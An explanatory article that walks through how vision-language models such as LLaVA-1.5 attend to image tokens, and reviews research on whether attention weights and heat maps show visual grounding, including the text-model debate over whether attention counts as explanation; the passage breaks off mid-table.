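# What attention to image tokens reveals about visual grounding in vision-language models

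## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what attention weights record

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and scanned forms, and answer questions about medical images. Most of the models that researchers study in detail combine a vision encoder, a neural network that turns the image into lists of numbers, with a language model, a second network that continues a text piece by piece. The language model draws on the image through attention, an operation in which each position in the input takes in information from other positions. The model computes the proportions, called attention weights, for each input. The weights are easy to extract and overlay on the image as a heat map, which researchers, product designers and auditors often read as a record of what the model looked at.

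Researchers examine attention to image tokens hoping to find grounding, a tie between the words of the answer and the content of the picture. Both "grounding" and "attention to the image" can mean several things, and many disagreements in this field come from measuring one and drawing a conclusion about another.

### From pixels to an answer

Studies in this area often use LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by connecting a ready-made vision encoder to a ready-made language model with a small network, as described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a park and asks "Is there a dog?"

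The program first scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, then cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide. This makes 576 patches, the number *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives for this model. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through its layers, where they exchange information. By the end, the vector for a patch of grass may hold information about the dog standing next to it. A heat map over the 576 positions relies on each vector still describing its own patch, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

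The projector, a two-layer network, then converts each of the 576 vectors into an image token, which has the same format the language model uses to represent words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the projector's two training stages. Engineers first train the projector alone on captioned pictures, keeping both large networks fixed. They then train the projector and the language model together on instructions and replies about images, many of them written by GPT-4.

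The language model, Vicuna, receives one sequence: a standing instruction, the image tokens, then the question, split into text tokens that are each a word or word fragment. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. As Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) point out in *What's in the Image?*, information can flow from the image to the question and from both to the answer, but not in the other direction. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens are therefore the same whatever the user asks, and the model can select the parts of the image that matter to the question only at the text tokens.

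The sequence passes through 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 24 in the vision encoder, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. If "Yes" scores highest, the model answers "Yes". For a longer answer, the model appends the new token to the sequence and repeats the procedure.

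### The attention formula

Every token has a vector, and each layer adds to that vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer makes two additions, one from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, and one from attention, the only step that moves information between tokens.

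Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the version of attention that nearly all these models use. It runs in several units side by side, the attention heads, each with its own four learned matrices. Write $x_i$ for the vector of the token that receives information and $x_j$ for that of a token that may supply it. A head computes a query, a key and a value:

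$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d_k$, measures how well the two tokens match. The division keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

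This $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one receiving token in one head sum to 1. Finally the head multiplies each value by its weight, passes it through the output matrix $W_O$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Suppose three tokens have match scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising one score therefore lowers the weights of all the other tokens. A head's weights always sum to 1, even when nothing in the sequence is useful to it. In practice, much of the excess weight goes to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive high weight whatever the query and add little content.

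LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. A single text token therefore has 1,024 × 576 weights on the image, or about 590,000. That is too many to inspect individually, and every heat map greatly condenses them.

### The contribution norm

What a head moves depends on both the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and the content $v_j W_O$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, since the query and key matrices determine which tokens a head draws from and the value and output matrices determine what it moves from them.

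Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a measurement. They took the length of the whole vector that one token adds to another through a head, the contribution norm:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert$$

The three tokens in the earlier example had weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their transformed contents have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1, their contribution norms are about 0.07, 0.49 and 0.09, so the token with by far the highest weight adds the least.

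Kobayashi and colleagues found this in BERT, an earlier text-only model, when they examined it on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The special tokens that mark the end of a passage received remarkably large weights, which had puzzled previous researchers. Measured by contribution norm, these tokens added little, because their content vectors tended to be short when their weights were high (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, later applied the same measure to the image tokens of vision-language models.

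The contribution norm is a better guide than the raw attention weight to how much a token passes on, but it doesn't capture direction. Two large contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a later layer may not use what an earlier one added. A large norm therefore shows that a token contributed to the text token's representation, but not that the answer depended on that contribution.

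### Models with separate cross-attention layers

LLaVA-1.5 puts image and text in one sequence, which *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominant design. The older alternative, which Flamingo made popular, keeps the image out of the text sequence. Text tokens attend to each other in the usual layers and to the image in added cross-attention layers. *NVLM* (2024) presents a family of models that covers both designs and a hybrid, which puts a thumbnail of the image in the text sequence and feeds the detailed tiles through cross-attention.

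In a single sequence, a text token's attention is split between image tokens and text tokens, so the image attention share (the sum of its weights over all image tokens) can be anything from 0 to 1. In a standard cross-attention layer, the text token attends only to image tokens, so its weights on them always sum to 1, whatever the image shows. The share is therefore uninformative in such a layer. The image's influence varies instead with the size of the update that the layer adds to the text token, which the weights don't record. Böhle and colleagues also note that image tokens in a single sequence pass through every layer and change along the way, while in the plain cross-attention design they stay as the encoder produced them.

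Some researchers confusingly use "cross-attention" for the text-to-image block of the ordinary attention weights in LLaVA-1.5, which has no separate cross-attention layers.

### What goes into a figure for "attention to the image"

Anyone who reports how much a model attends to an image has made at least four choices, and each can change the result.

The first choice in making an attention map is which receiving token to use. In "Is there a dog?" it could be the token "dog", the last token before the answer, or the tokens of the answer itself. The maps for these tokens can differ a great deal because image content often travels in two steps, first to the question tokens and then to the last token. According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), this is the main route, and cutting the direct link from the image to the last token had a negligible effect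 on the tasks tested. A map of the last token's attention to the image can therefore miss most of the image information that reaches it.

The choice of heads and layers also matters. Kaduri and colleagues measured the image attention share in InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, while it described 80 photographs. The share was high in layers 0 to 5, dropped steeply, and rose moderately between layers 20 and 40. An average over all layers would hide these differences. Heads differ too. *Gaze Heads* (2026) reports that under 9% of heads shift their attention, token by token, to the region the model is describing.

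A third choice is whether to measure how much attention the image receives or where in the image it falls. The image attention share measures only the amount. An attention map, which lays the weights out over the picture, shows the location but often loses the amount. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, for example, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) average the weights over heads and answer tokens, then rescale the result to sum to 1 over the patches. After that step, a layer that gives the image 2% of its weight and a layer that gives it 90% can produce identical maps.

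Last comes averaging, where even the order of operations matters. Take an invented picture of four patches (dog, sky, grass and fence) and two heads, with the remaining weight on text:

| | Head A | Head B | Mean of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the dog patch | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Weight on the sky patch | 0.004 | 0.64 | 0.322 |
| Weight on all four patches | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.425 |
| Dog patch as a share of image weight | 80% | 10% | 14% or 45% |

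Head A puts almost none of its weight on the image, but most of that small amount falls on the dog. Head B puts most of its weight on the image, and most of that on the sky. If we average the heads and then rescale, the dog gets 14% of the map, less than the 25% an even spread would give it, and the sky gets 76%. If we instead rescale each head before averaging, the same attention weights give the dog 45% and the sky 44%, making the dog the brightest patch.

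### Localisation, evidence use and a correct answer

Writers use "grounding" for at least three properties of a model's behaviour.

Localisation means that the model's attention, or a position stated in its answer, falls on the region the question is about. Researchers check this by comparing that location with a box drawn by a person. Evidence use means that the answer depends on the relevant image content and changes when that content changes. An attention map alone cannot establish this, so researchers have to alter the image and run the model again. A correct answer is one that matches the label.

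Any of the three can occur without the other two. For example, suppose a user asks for the colour of a dog's collar, which is blue. Localisation occurs alone if the attention map highlights exactly the collar, but the model answers "red" and still answers "red" after someone edits the image to make the collar green.

Now suppose the park contains a fox and no dog. The model answers "Yes" to "Is there a dog?", but answers "No" when the editor replaces the fox with a bush. The wrong answer therefore depended on the relevant animal. The last token's attention may still have been concentrated on the fence, if the question tokens had already collected the information about the fox. In that case, the model used the relevant evidence, but the last token's attention map did not locate it and the answer was wrong.

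In the remaining case, a user asks a model what colour the bananas in a bowl are. The model correctly answers "yellow" with its attention on the tablecloth, but it also answers "yellow" when the bananas are green, because it is relying on the usual colour of bananas.

Real models often attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) tests models on questions about text in photographs and divides the attention inside the box that holds the answer by the average over boxes of the same size. This ratio was well above 1 in most layers of all the models tested, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones.

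### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat map that accompanies an answer is also an explanation of it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because the judge will act on it.

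In their view, human judgement should therefore not be used to test faithfulness. People can tell whether a map looks sensible, but this only measures its plausibility. Labels drawn by people have the same problem, because they mark what a model should have used. Suppose a model answers "Yes, there is a dog" because it detected a leash. A faithful map would highlight the leash, which would look like a mistake. A map centred on the dog would look right but misrepresent what the model used. An attention map that matches a human-drawn box has therefore passed a test of localisation, but it may still not be faithful.

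Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. The usual check for heat maps, called erasure, is to remove the regions marked as important and see whether the output changes. Erasure assumes that each region contributes independently of the others, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a set of proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

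### POPE, the language prior and AUROC

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark that many experiments on attention use because its questions have checkable answers. For each of 500 photographs, it asks "Is there a … in the image?" about six objects, three present and three absent. The benchmark has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, from the most frequent objects in the whole collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside what is in the picture. The last version, called adversarial, is the hardest because the absent objects are plausible guesses, such as a dog in a park with a leash and a ball.

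Such guesses come from the language prior, which is what the model would answer from the text and its training, without the image. Some early models relied on it overwhelmingly. The original LLaVA said "yes" to 99% of the questions on the adversarial version and so scored barely above 50%. Liu and colleagues attributed this tendency to a lack of yes/no questions in its training data, and LLaVA-1.5 largely lost it. A model can still fall back on the prior when it loses access to the image. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), captions relied heavily on generic priors after the experimenters switched off 50 of the attention heads that contribute most to vision.

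POPE's limits affect everything built on it. It scores only whether answers are correct, and a model can answer correctly without localising anything. Some of its labels are also wrong or ambiguous. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. Many models now get more than 90% right on both kinds of question, so there are few real errors to study, and mislabelled questions account for a larger share of the apparent errors.

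Researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to show how well a score, such as the image attention share, separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.3 and two wrong ones score 0.4 and 0.2, the correct answer has the higher score in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is 1 if the score separates the answers perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Calculating it requires no cut-off point, but the result depends on the labels. *SpecLook* (2026) reports that, for one model, the AUROC of a score for predicting which POPE answers are right rose from 0.805 to 0.896 when the same answers were graded with the corrected labels instead of the originals.

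### Three views of the weights

Researchers disagree about whether attention to the image shows grounding. One view is that it does, because the attention map tends to fall on the region the question concerns, as in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, and so shows what the model has found. A second view, for which Mann and colleagues supply much of the recent evidence, is that attention weights do not explain answers, because the model needs attention to take in the picture but the shape of the map is almost no guide to whether the answer is right. The third view, which *Gaze Heads* represents, is that the weights are informative in a few heads, layers and moments, and that averaging them with the rest hides this information.

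## The case that attention to the image shows grounding

The main argument for reading attention as grounding comes from the architecture. In a model like LLaVA-1.5, image content can reach a text token only through attention. A text token that puts almost no weight on a group of image tokens can take almost nothing from them directly. For a group $R$ and a single head,

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j \in R} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O \Big\rVert \;\le\; \Big(\sum_{j \in R} \alpha_{ij}\Big)\, \max_{j \in R} \lVert v_j W_O \rVert$$

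If a group of image tokens receives 2% of a token's attention weight, the length of its contribution is at most 2% of that of the group's longest content vector. Attention weights therefore limit what the model can use.

This view can hold even if attention weights don't explain everything the model does. In *NAS-PO*, An, Xiang and colleagues (2026) treat attention as the model's own routing mechanism and say they don't offer a complete causal account of the model's behaviour.

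The limit is also looser than it appears, because it covers only one head at one step, and image content often reaches the last token through the question tokens. A high weight allows a token to use a patch but doesn't show that the answer depended on it. Supporters therefore need experimental evidence. Some of it concerns a few heads whose attention maps reliably fall on a named object, attention to the visual evidence in deep layers, or the effect of raising image attention at run time. The broader case rests on comparisons with people and on experiments with cropping, deletion and training.

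### Machine attention and human attention

Researchers were reading attention maps before today's vision-language models existed. Around 2015, visual question answering systems began to compute an explicit map over the image as a step towards the answer. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, tested whether these maps matched the regions that people use.

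Das and colleagues showed online workers a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to rub with the mouse to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. A second group, who saw only the partly sharpened pictures, answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals. The sharpened regions, which served as human attention maps, therefore captured nearly everything the questions required. The researchers then scaled the human and machine maps to a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the cells by attention and correlated the rankings.

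| Source of the map | Correlation with human maps | After correcting for centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Generic saliency model, given no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

The generic model predicts where people look when they view a picture freely, and it matched the human maps far better than either question-answering system. Much of its advantage came from favouring the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put things and which questions tend to be about. A map that highlights only the centre correlates 0.458 with the human maps. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not correlate positively with the centre, the question-answering systems matched them better than the generic model did, a result they called promising.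 But this filter penalises any map that favours the centre, and a correlation of 0.114 is still weak.

In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) weights attention by gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an attention weight changed slightly. Shen reports a better match with human attention than earlier methods. However, agreement with people only tests localisation.

### Cropping the image where attention falls

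A more practical test is whether the map helps find the answer. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* begins with evidence that these models often misread small details. On questions about text in photographs, LLaVA-1.5 answered 50.7% correctly when the relevant text filled at least 5% of the image, but only 39.4% when it filled less than 0.5%. Adding an enlarged crop around the human-drawn box raised accuracy on the smallest text to 70.0%.

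The experimenters then replaced the human-drawn box with the model's own attention. For each image patch, they divided the attention weight from the first answer token by the weight the model produced when asked for a general description. This reduces the influence of patches that attract attention whatever the question. A program slid windows of several sizes over the resulting map, chose the one that stood out most from its surroundings, and enlarged that part of the image. The model then answered the question again using both the original image and the crop.

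Cropping by attention raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the text questions from 47.8% to 55.2%, a little under half of the gain of about 17 points from human-drawn crops, averaged over all sizes of text. Crops chosen by separate vision programs raised accuracy only to between 48.6% and 49.4%, which suggests that the gain does not come merely from giving the model a second picture. On V*, a benchmark of small details in very large photographs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.3%, but only to 47.6% without computing the map separately for each block of the photograph.

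This is good evidence of localisation, because the attention map contained information about where the answer was, and the model answered better once it received that region in more detail. The first, wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have used the right patches but found too little detail in them, or it may have attended to them without using them. Cropping helped little with counting and with relations between objects, where the evidence is in several places.

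### Deleting what the map marks

In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) made attention maps for questions about charts. They combined the attention from each answer token to the image across all heads and layers, then laid the result over the chart. They say a deletion test validates the causal faithfulness of these maps.

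Attention can pass such a test without being the best available guide. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight ways of ranking parts of the input, including attention rollout, which follows attention through successive layers. Rollout carried real information about which parts mattered, but other methods captured more. One score measures how well the output recovers when restoring the highest-ranked parts first, and another measures how much of it survives when deleting those parts first. On MMStar, a general benchmark of image questions, rollout scored 0.681 for restoration, where higher is better, against 0.726 for the best method. For deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.370 against 0.303, and only one of the eight methods did worse.

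### Training a model to attend to the right patches

If attention limits what a model can use, teaching it to attend to the right patches should improve its answers. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) tested this in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* by adding a second objective to ordinary training. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the next token of the correct answer.

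For each training question, a program marks the image patches that hold the evidence. It marks the crossings if the task is to count where two lines cross, and the patches along the line if the task is to say whether a line joins two labelled nodes. For photographs, it uses existing annotations, such as the centre of an object. The program then spreads each mark slightly over neighbouring patches and rescales the result to sum to 1, which gives the target map, $P$.

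Next, the program takes the attention weights from the last answer token to the image tokens. It rescales them to sum to 1 in each head and averages the heads, which gives one map $Q^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$. The KL attention loss measures how far these maps are from the target, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaging over the $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLAL}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j} P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j^{(l)}}$$

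Suppose a picture has four patches, and the target puts 0.7 on the dog and 0.1 on each of the others. A map identical to the target has a loss of 0, and an even spread has a loss of 0.45. A map with 0.1 on the dog and 0.3 on each other patch has a loss of 1.03. Training adds this loss to the ordinary one with equal weight and adjusts the model to reduce both.

Because of the rescaling, the loss depends only on where attention falls within the image, not on how much attention the image gets. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki still present the image's low share of attention as part of the problem. Averaged over layers, the last answer token gave the image about 11% of its attention in LLaVA-1.5 and 2.3% in Qwen2.5-VL.

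They compared the original models with versions fine-tuned (trained further) on each task, with and without the attention loss. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 47.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| Say whether a line joins two nodes | 49.6 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
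| Give the position of a red square in a grid | 6.1 | 28.6 | 44.9 |
| Point to an object in a photograph | 16.8 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Box the object that a phrase describes (RefCOCO) | 90.1 | 90.7 | 91.5 |

The gains were large on the drawings and on pointing but small on RefCOCO, where the original model already did well. Some of the skill carried over to photographs. After training on the grid alone, the model with the attention loss pointed correctly in 22.0% of them, compared with 16.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

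The attention measurements are less favourable to the view that an ordinary model's attention map shows grounding. In the counting task, the patches with the crossings received less attention than the average image patch, both in the original models and after ordinary fine-tuning. Only training with the attention loss raised them above average. Yet Qwen2.5-VL counted correctly 47.6% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and ordinary fine-tuning added 15 points. The model could evidently improve a great deal without an attention map that highlighted the crossings.

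This seems to conflict with the above-average attention that *MLLMs Know Where to Look* reports for text in photographs, but the measurements differ. Those experiments measured attention from the first answer token and corrected for attention that a general request also attracts, while Esmaeilkhani and Latecki used the last answer token without that correction. The two researchers have since grown more sceptical of attention. In *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026), they call it "an indirect and often unstable explanation" and train the image tokens' vectors instead.

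### Would irrelevant regions have worked as well?

Showing that a gain from training on the right regions depends on those regions requires checking that training on the wrong ones would not produce the same gain. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reports this control for two older methods, HINT and SCR. Both trained a model to rely on regions that people had marked as important, and both had raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a benchmark where models that rely on the language prior do badly because the usual answers differ between the training and test questions.

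Without either method, the model scored 40.1%. HINT raised this to 48.2% with the human-marked regions, 48.0% with the markings inverted so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and 48.1% with random regions. SCR raised it to 49.1%, 49.2% and 49.1% in the same three conditions.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra objective had made the model forget the usual answers from training. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQAv2, a benchmark where the usual answers stay the same, it lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. A model trained with a penalty that used no image regions, and only pushed all answer scores towards zero on 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2.

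Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, replied that such tests had given the methods little chance to work. These older models received a list of detected objects instead of image patches, and the list contained everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions. The usual practice of marking objects as relevant by location alone also marked many irrelevant ones. Reich and Schultz added the missing objects during training, matched objects by content as well as location, and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything needed.

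One of the methods trained attention weights directly. Under the usual conditions, it lowered accuracy on questions with unfamiliar answer patterns from 55.9% to 55.3%, but with the corrections it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 66.2%. With targets based on location alone, it reached 64.0%. More accurate targets therefore helped, although the corrections relied on annotations that a working system would not have.

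The objection applies to the KL attention loss only by analogy, because HINT and SCR acted on gradients, not attention weights. Forgetting the usual answers is also unlikely to explain gains on tasks whose training and test questions come from the same collections. But Esmaeilkhani and Latecki varied only the layers, the heads and the weight of their loss, and never trained on irrelevant targets. In the pointing tasks, the target map also marks the position that the model has to state, so the loss supplies the answer a second time in another form. Training with shuffled maps would separate the value of the right location from the effect of adding a second objective.

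### Reinforcing attention that accompanies correct answers

NAS-PO needs no marked regions. An and colleagues start from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses to a question and a program rewards those with the correct final answer. The standard method, GRPO, then makes the tokens of better-than-average responses more likely. A correct guess based on the text gets the same reward as a correct answer based on careful reading of the image.

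To distinguish the two, An and colleagues split the attention that response token $t$ gives to image token $j$ in the last layer, averaged over heads, into two factors:

$$a_t(j) = m_t\,\rho_t(j)$$

Here $m_t$ is the share of attention that goes to the image, described as *whether* the token relies on the image, and $\rho_t$ is the attention map rescaled to sum to 1, which describes *where* that attention goes. If a token gives 20% of its attention to the image and half of that goes to the dog, then $m_t = 0.2$, $\rho_t$ is 0.5 on the dog, and the dog receives $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ of the token's total attention.

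Training uses the factors in two ways. Responses with a higher image attention share cause larger updates, which make a response more likely if its answer was correct and less likely if it was wrong. For responses that did better than average, a second term keeps both factors close to their values when the model generated the response. Wrong answers aren't used as examples of bad attention, because the mistake may lie in later arithmetic. Over eight sets of test questions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 68.0% accuracy with this training, compared with 63.5% with GRPO. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.7%, compared with 69.6%.

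An and colleagues then tested whether the answers depended on the attended regions. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they ranked the image patches by $\rho$, after subtracting the pattern found at tokens that barely depend on the image. They painted over the top 15% with the image's average colour and measured the share of answers that became wrong, then did the same with the bottom 15%. The difference between the two rates, which they call visual-routing sensitivity, was 0.31 with NAS-PO and 0.13 with GRPO.

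This supports the view more directly than a match with human-drawn boxes, because it tests whether the model uses the evidence. Even the GRPO model's map was somewhat informative. But the lowest-ranked patches are an easy comparison. In a geometry diagram, many of them may be blank paper, so a map that only separated ink from background could score above zero. The score can also rise without the map ranking patches any better, if the model relies more on the image overall, as NAS-PO's training encourages.

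An and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately, and each improved accuracy. But neither they nor Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained with shuffled attention targets, so neither study rules out that directing attention to the wrong locations would have produced some of the same gain.

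## The case that attention weights do not explain answers

The argument that attention weights do not explain answers was first made about text models. In 2019, many language models with attention were still recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the word vectors, and a classifier turned the average into a prediction. Researchers shaded each word by its attention weight and presented the shading as the reason for the prediction.

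### Two tests on text models

Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, words with high weights should rank high on other measures of importance, and moving the weight to other words should change the prediction. They tested recurrent networks that classified film reviews, tweets, news and hospital records, answered questions about a passage, or judged whether one sentence follows from another.

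They compared attention with two measures. The gradient shows how much the prediction would change if a word's input changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. Leave-one-out shows how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with attention, where 1 means both rank the words in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Ranges span the values for the two classes.

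| Task | Gradient, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradient, each word processed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The correlations were weak in recurrent networks but much stronger in a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the recurrent part caused the weak correlations, since it lets any word's vector hold information about every other word. They conceded that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, and that many irrelevant words may add noise to a rank correlation. However, the two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either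 did with attention, which noise alone would not explain.

To test the effect of moving the weights, they kept a trained network's word vectors and replaced only its attention. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held a large share. For each example, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for the question-answering tasks). In one negative film review, the original weight fell on "waste". The search found alternative weights that put it on "was" instead, with the same predicted probability that the review was negative. Many examples had such alternatives. The main exception was patients whom the network classed as diabetic, probably because those predictions depend on a few highly indicative words.

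### How two weightings can give the same output

Take two tokens whose transformed contents are nearly alike:

$$v_1 = (2.0,\; 1.0), \qquad v_2 = (1.9,\; 1.1)$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the attention layer outputs (1.99, 1.01). With the weights swapped, it outputs (1.91, 1.09). Suppose the classifier adds the first number to half of the second and converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function. The sums are 2.495 and 2.455, and the probabilities are 92.4% and 92.1%. Swapping the weights moves the bright spot on the heat map from one token to the other but changes the predicted probability by only 0.3 percentage points.

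If the second token's content were instead (−1.9, −1.1), the same swap would change the probability from 88% to 12%. How much a weight matters therefore depends on how much the tokens' contents differ, which a heat map doesn't show.

### Removing inputs in order of attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They checked only whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that reach the attention layer, regardless of how earlier layers had changed the words. Their networks sorted documents into five or ten classes. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again.

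The first tests used networks that attend to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the collection, neither removal changed the predicted class. Redundancy may partly explain this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

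Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one at a time until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Removing vectors in order of attention often changed the class sooner than removing them at random, but ranking them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight worked better. In each of the 16 networks that mixed context into the word vectors, documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. With either order, they often had to remove a large part of the document, and a set that large is a poor explanation even if the order is right.

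When Serrano and Smith trained networks without the mixing step, far fewer removals were enough to flip the decision, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's finding for words processed separately. The comparison also somewhat favours the gradient, because the gradient is computed from the decision that the removals are meant to flip. A high attention weight might instead mark a vector that pushed towards another class, as Serrano and Smith acknowledge.

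### A possible explanation and the true one

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing, but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had edited the weights directly for each example. In a working network, the weights come from parameters trained together with the rest of the model, and nobody had shown that any such network would produce the alternatives. Finding alternatives for single examples proves little, because the search could adjust many weights to match one output. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which gave the search 179 weights to adjust.

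Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention can provide *an* explanation without being *the* explanation. Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste of time", and either phrase would be enough for a negative verdict. If a network attended to "waste" and used it to reach that verdict, that remains true even though the network could have attended to "dull" instead. Alternative attention patterns are a serious objection only if the goal is to find the one true account of the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternatives matter for that goal, provided that a real network can produce them.

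"Attention is Not Not Explanation" proposes four tests. One replaces the learned weights with uniform ones and retrains the network to see whether it needs attention. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so the paper excludes them from the debate on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

Another test retrains the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary because of the starting point alone. They varied little for short film reviews but a great deal for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those patients is weaker evidence that attention does not explain answers.

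A third test applies fixed attention weights from another source to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. If the recurrent network's weights mark useful words, they should help this classifier too.

The last test trains a complete adversary, a second network that has to match the first one's predictions on all examples while attending differently. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

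where TVD is the distance between the two networks' predictions, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the adversary should attend differently. The table shows the results as F1 scores, which combine how many positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive calls are right.

| | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
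|---|---|---|---|---|
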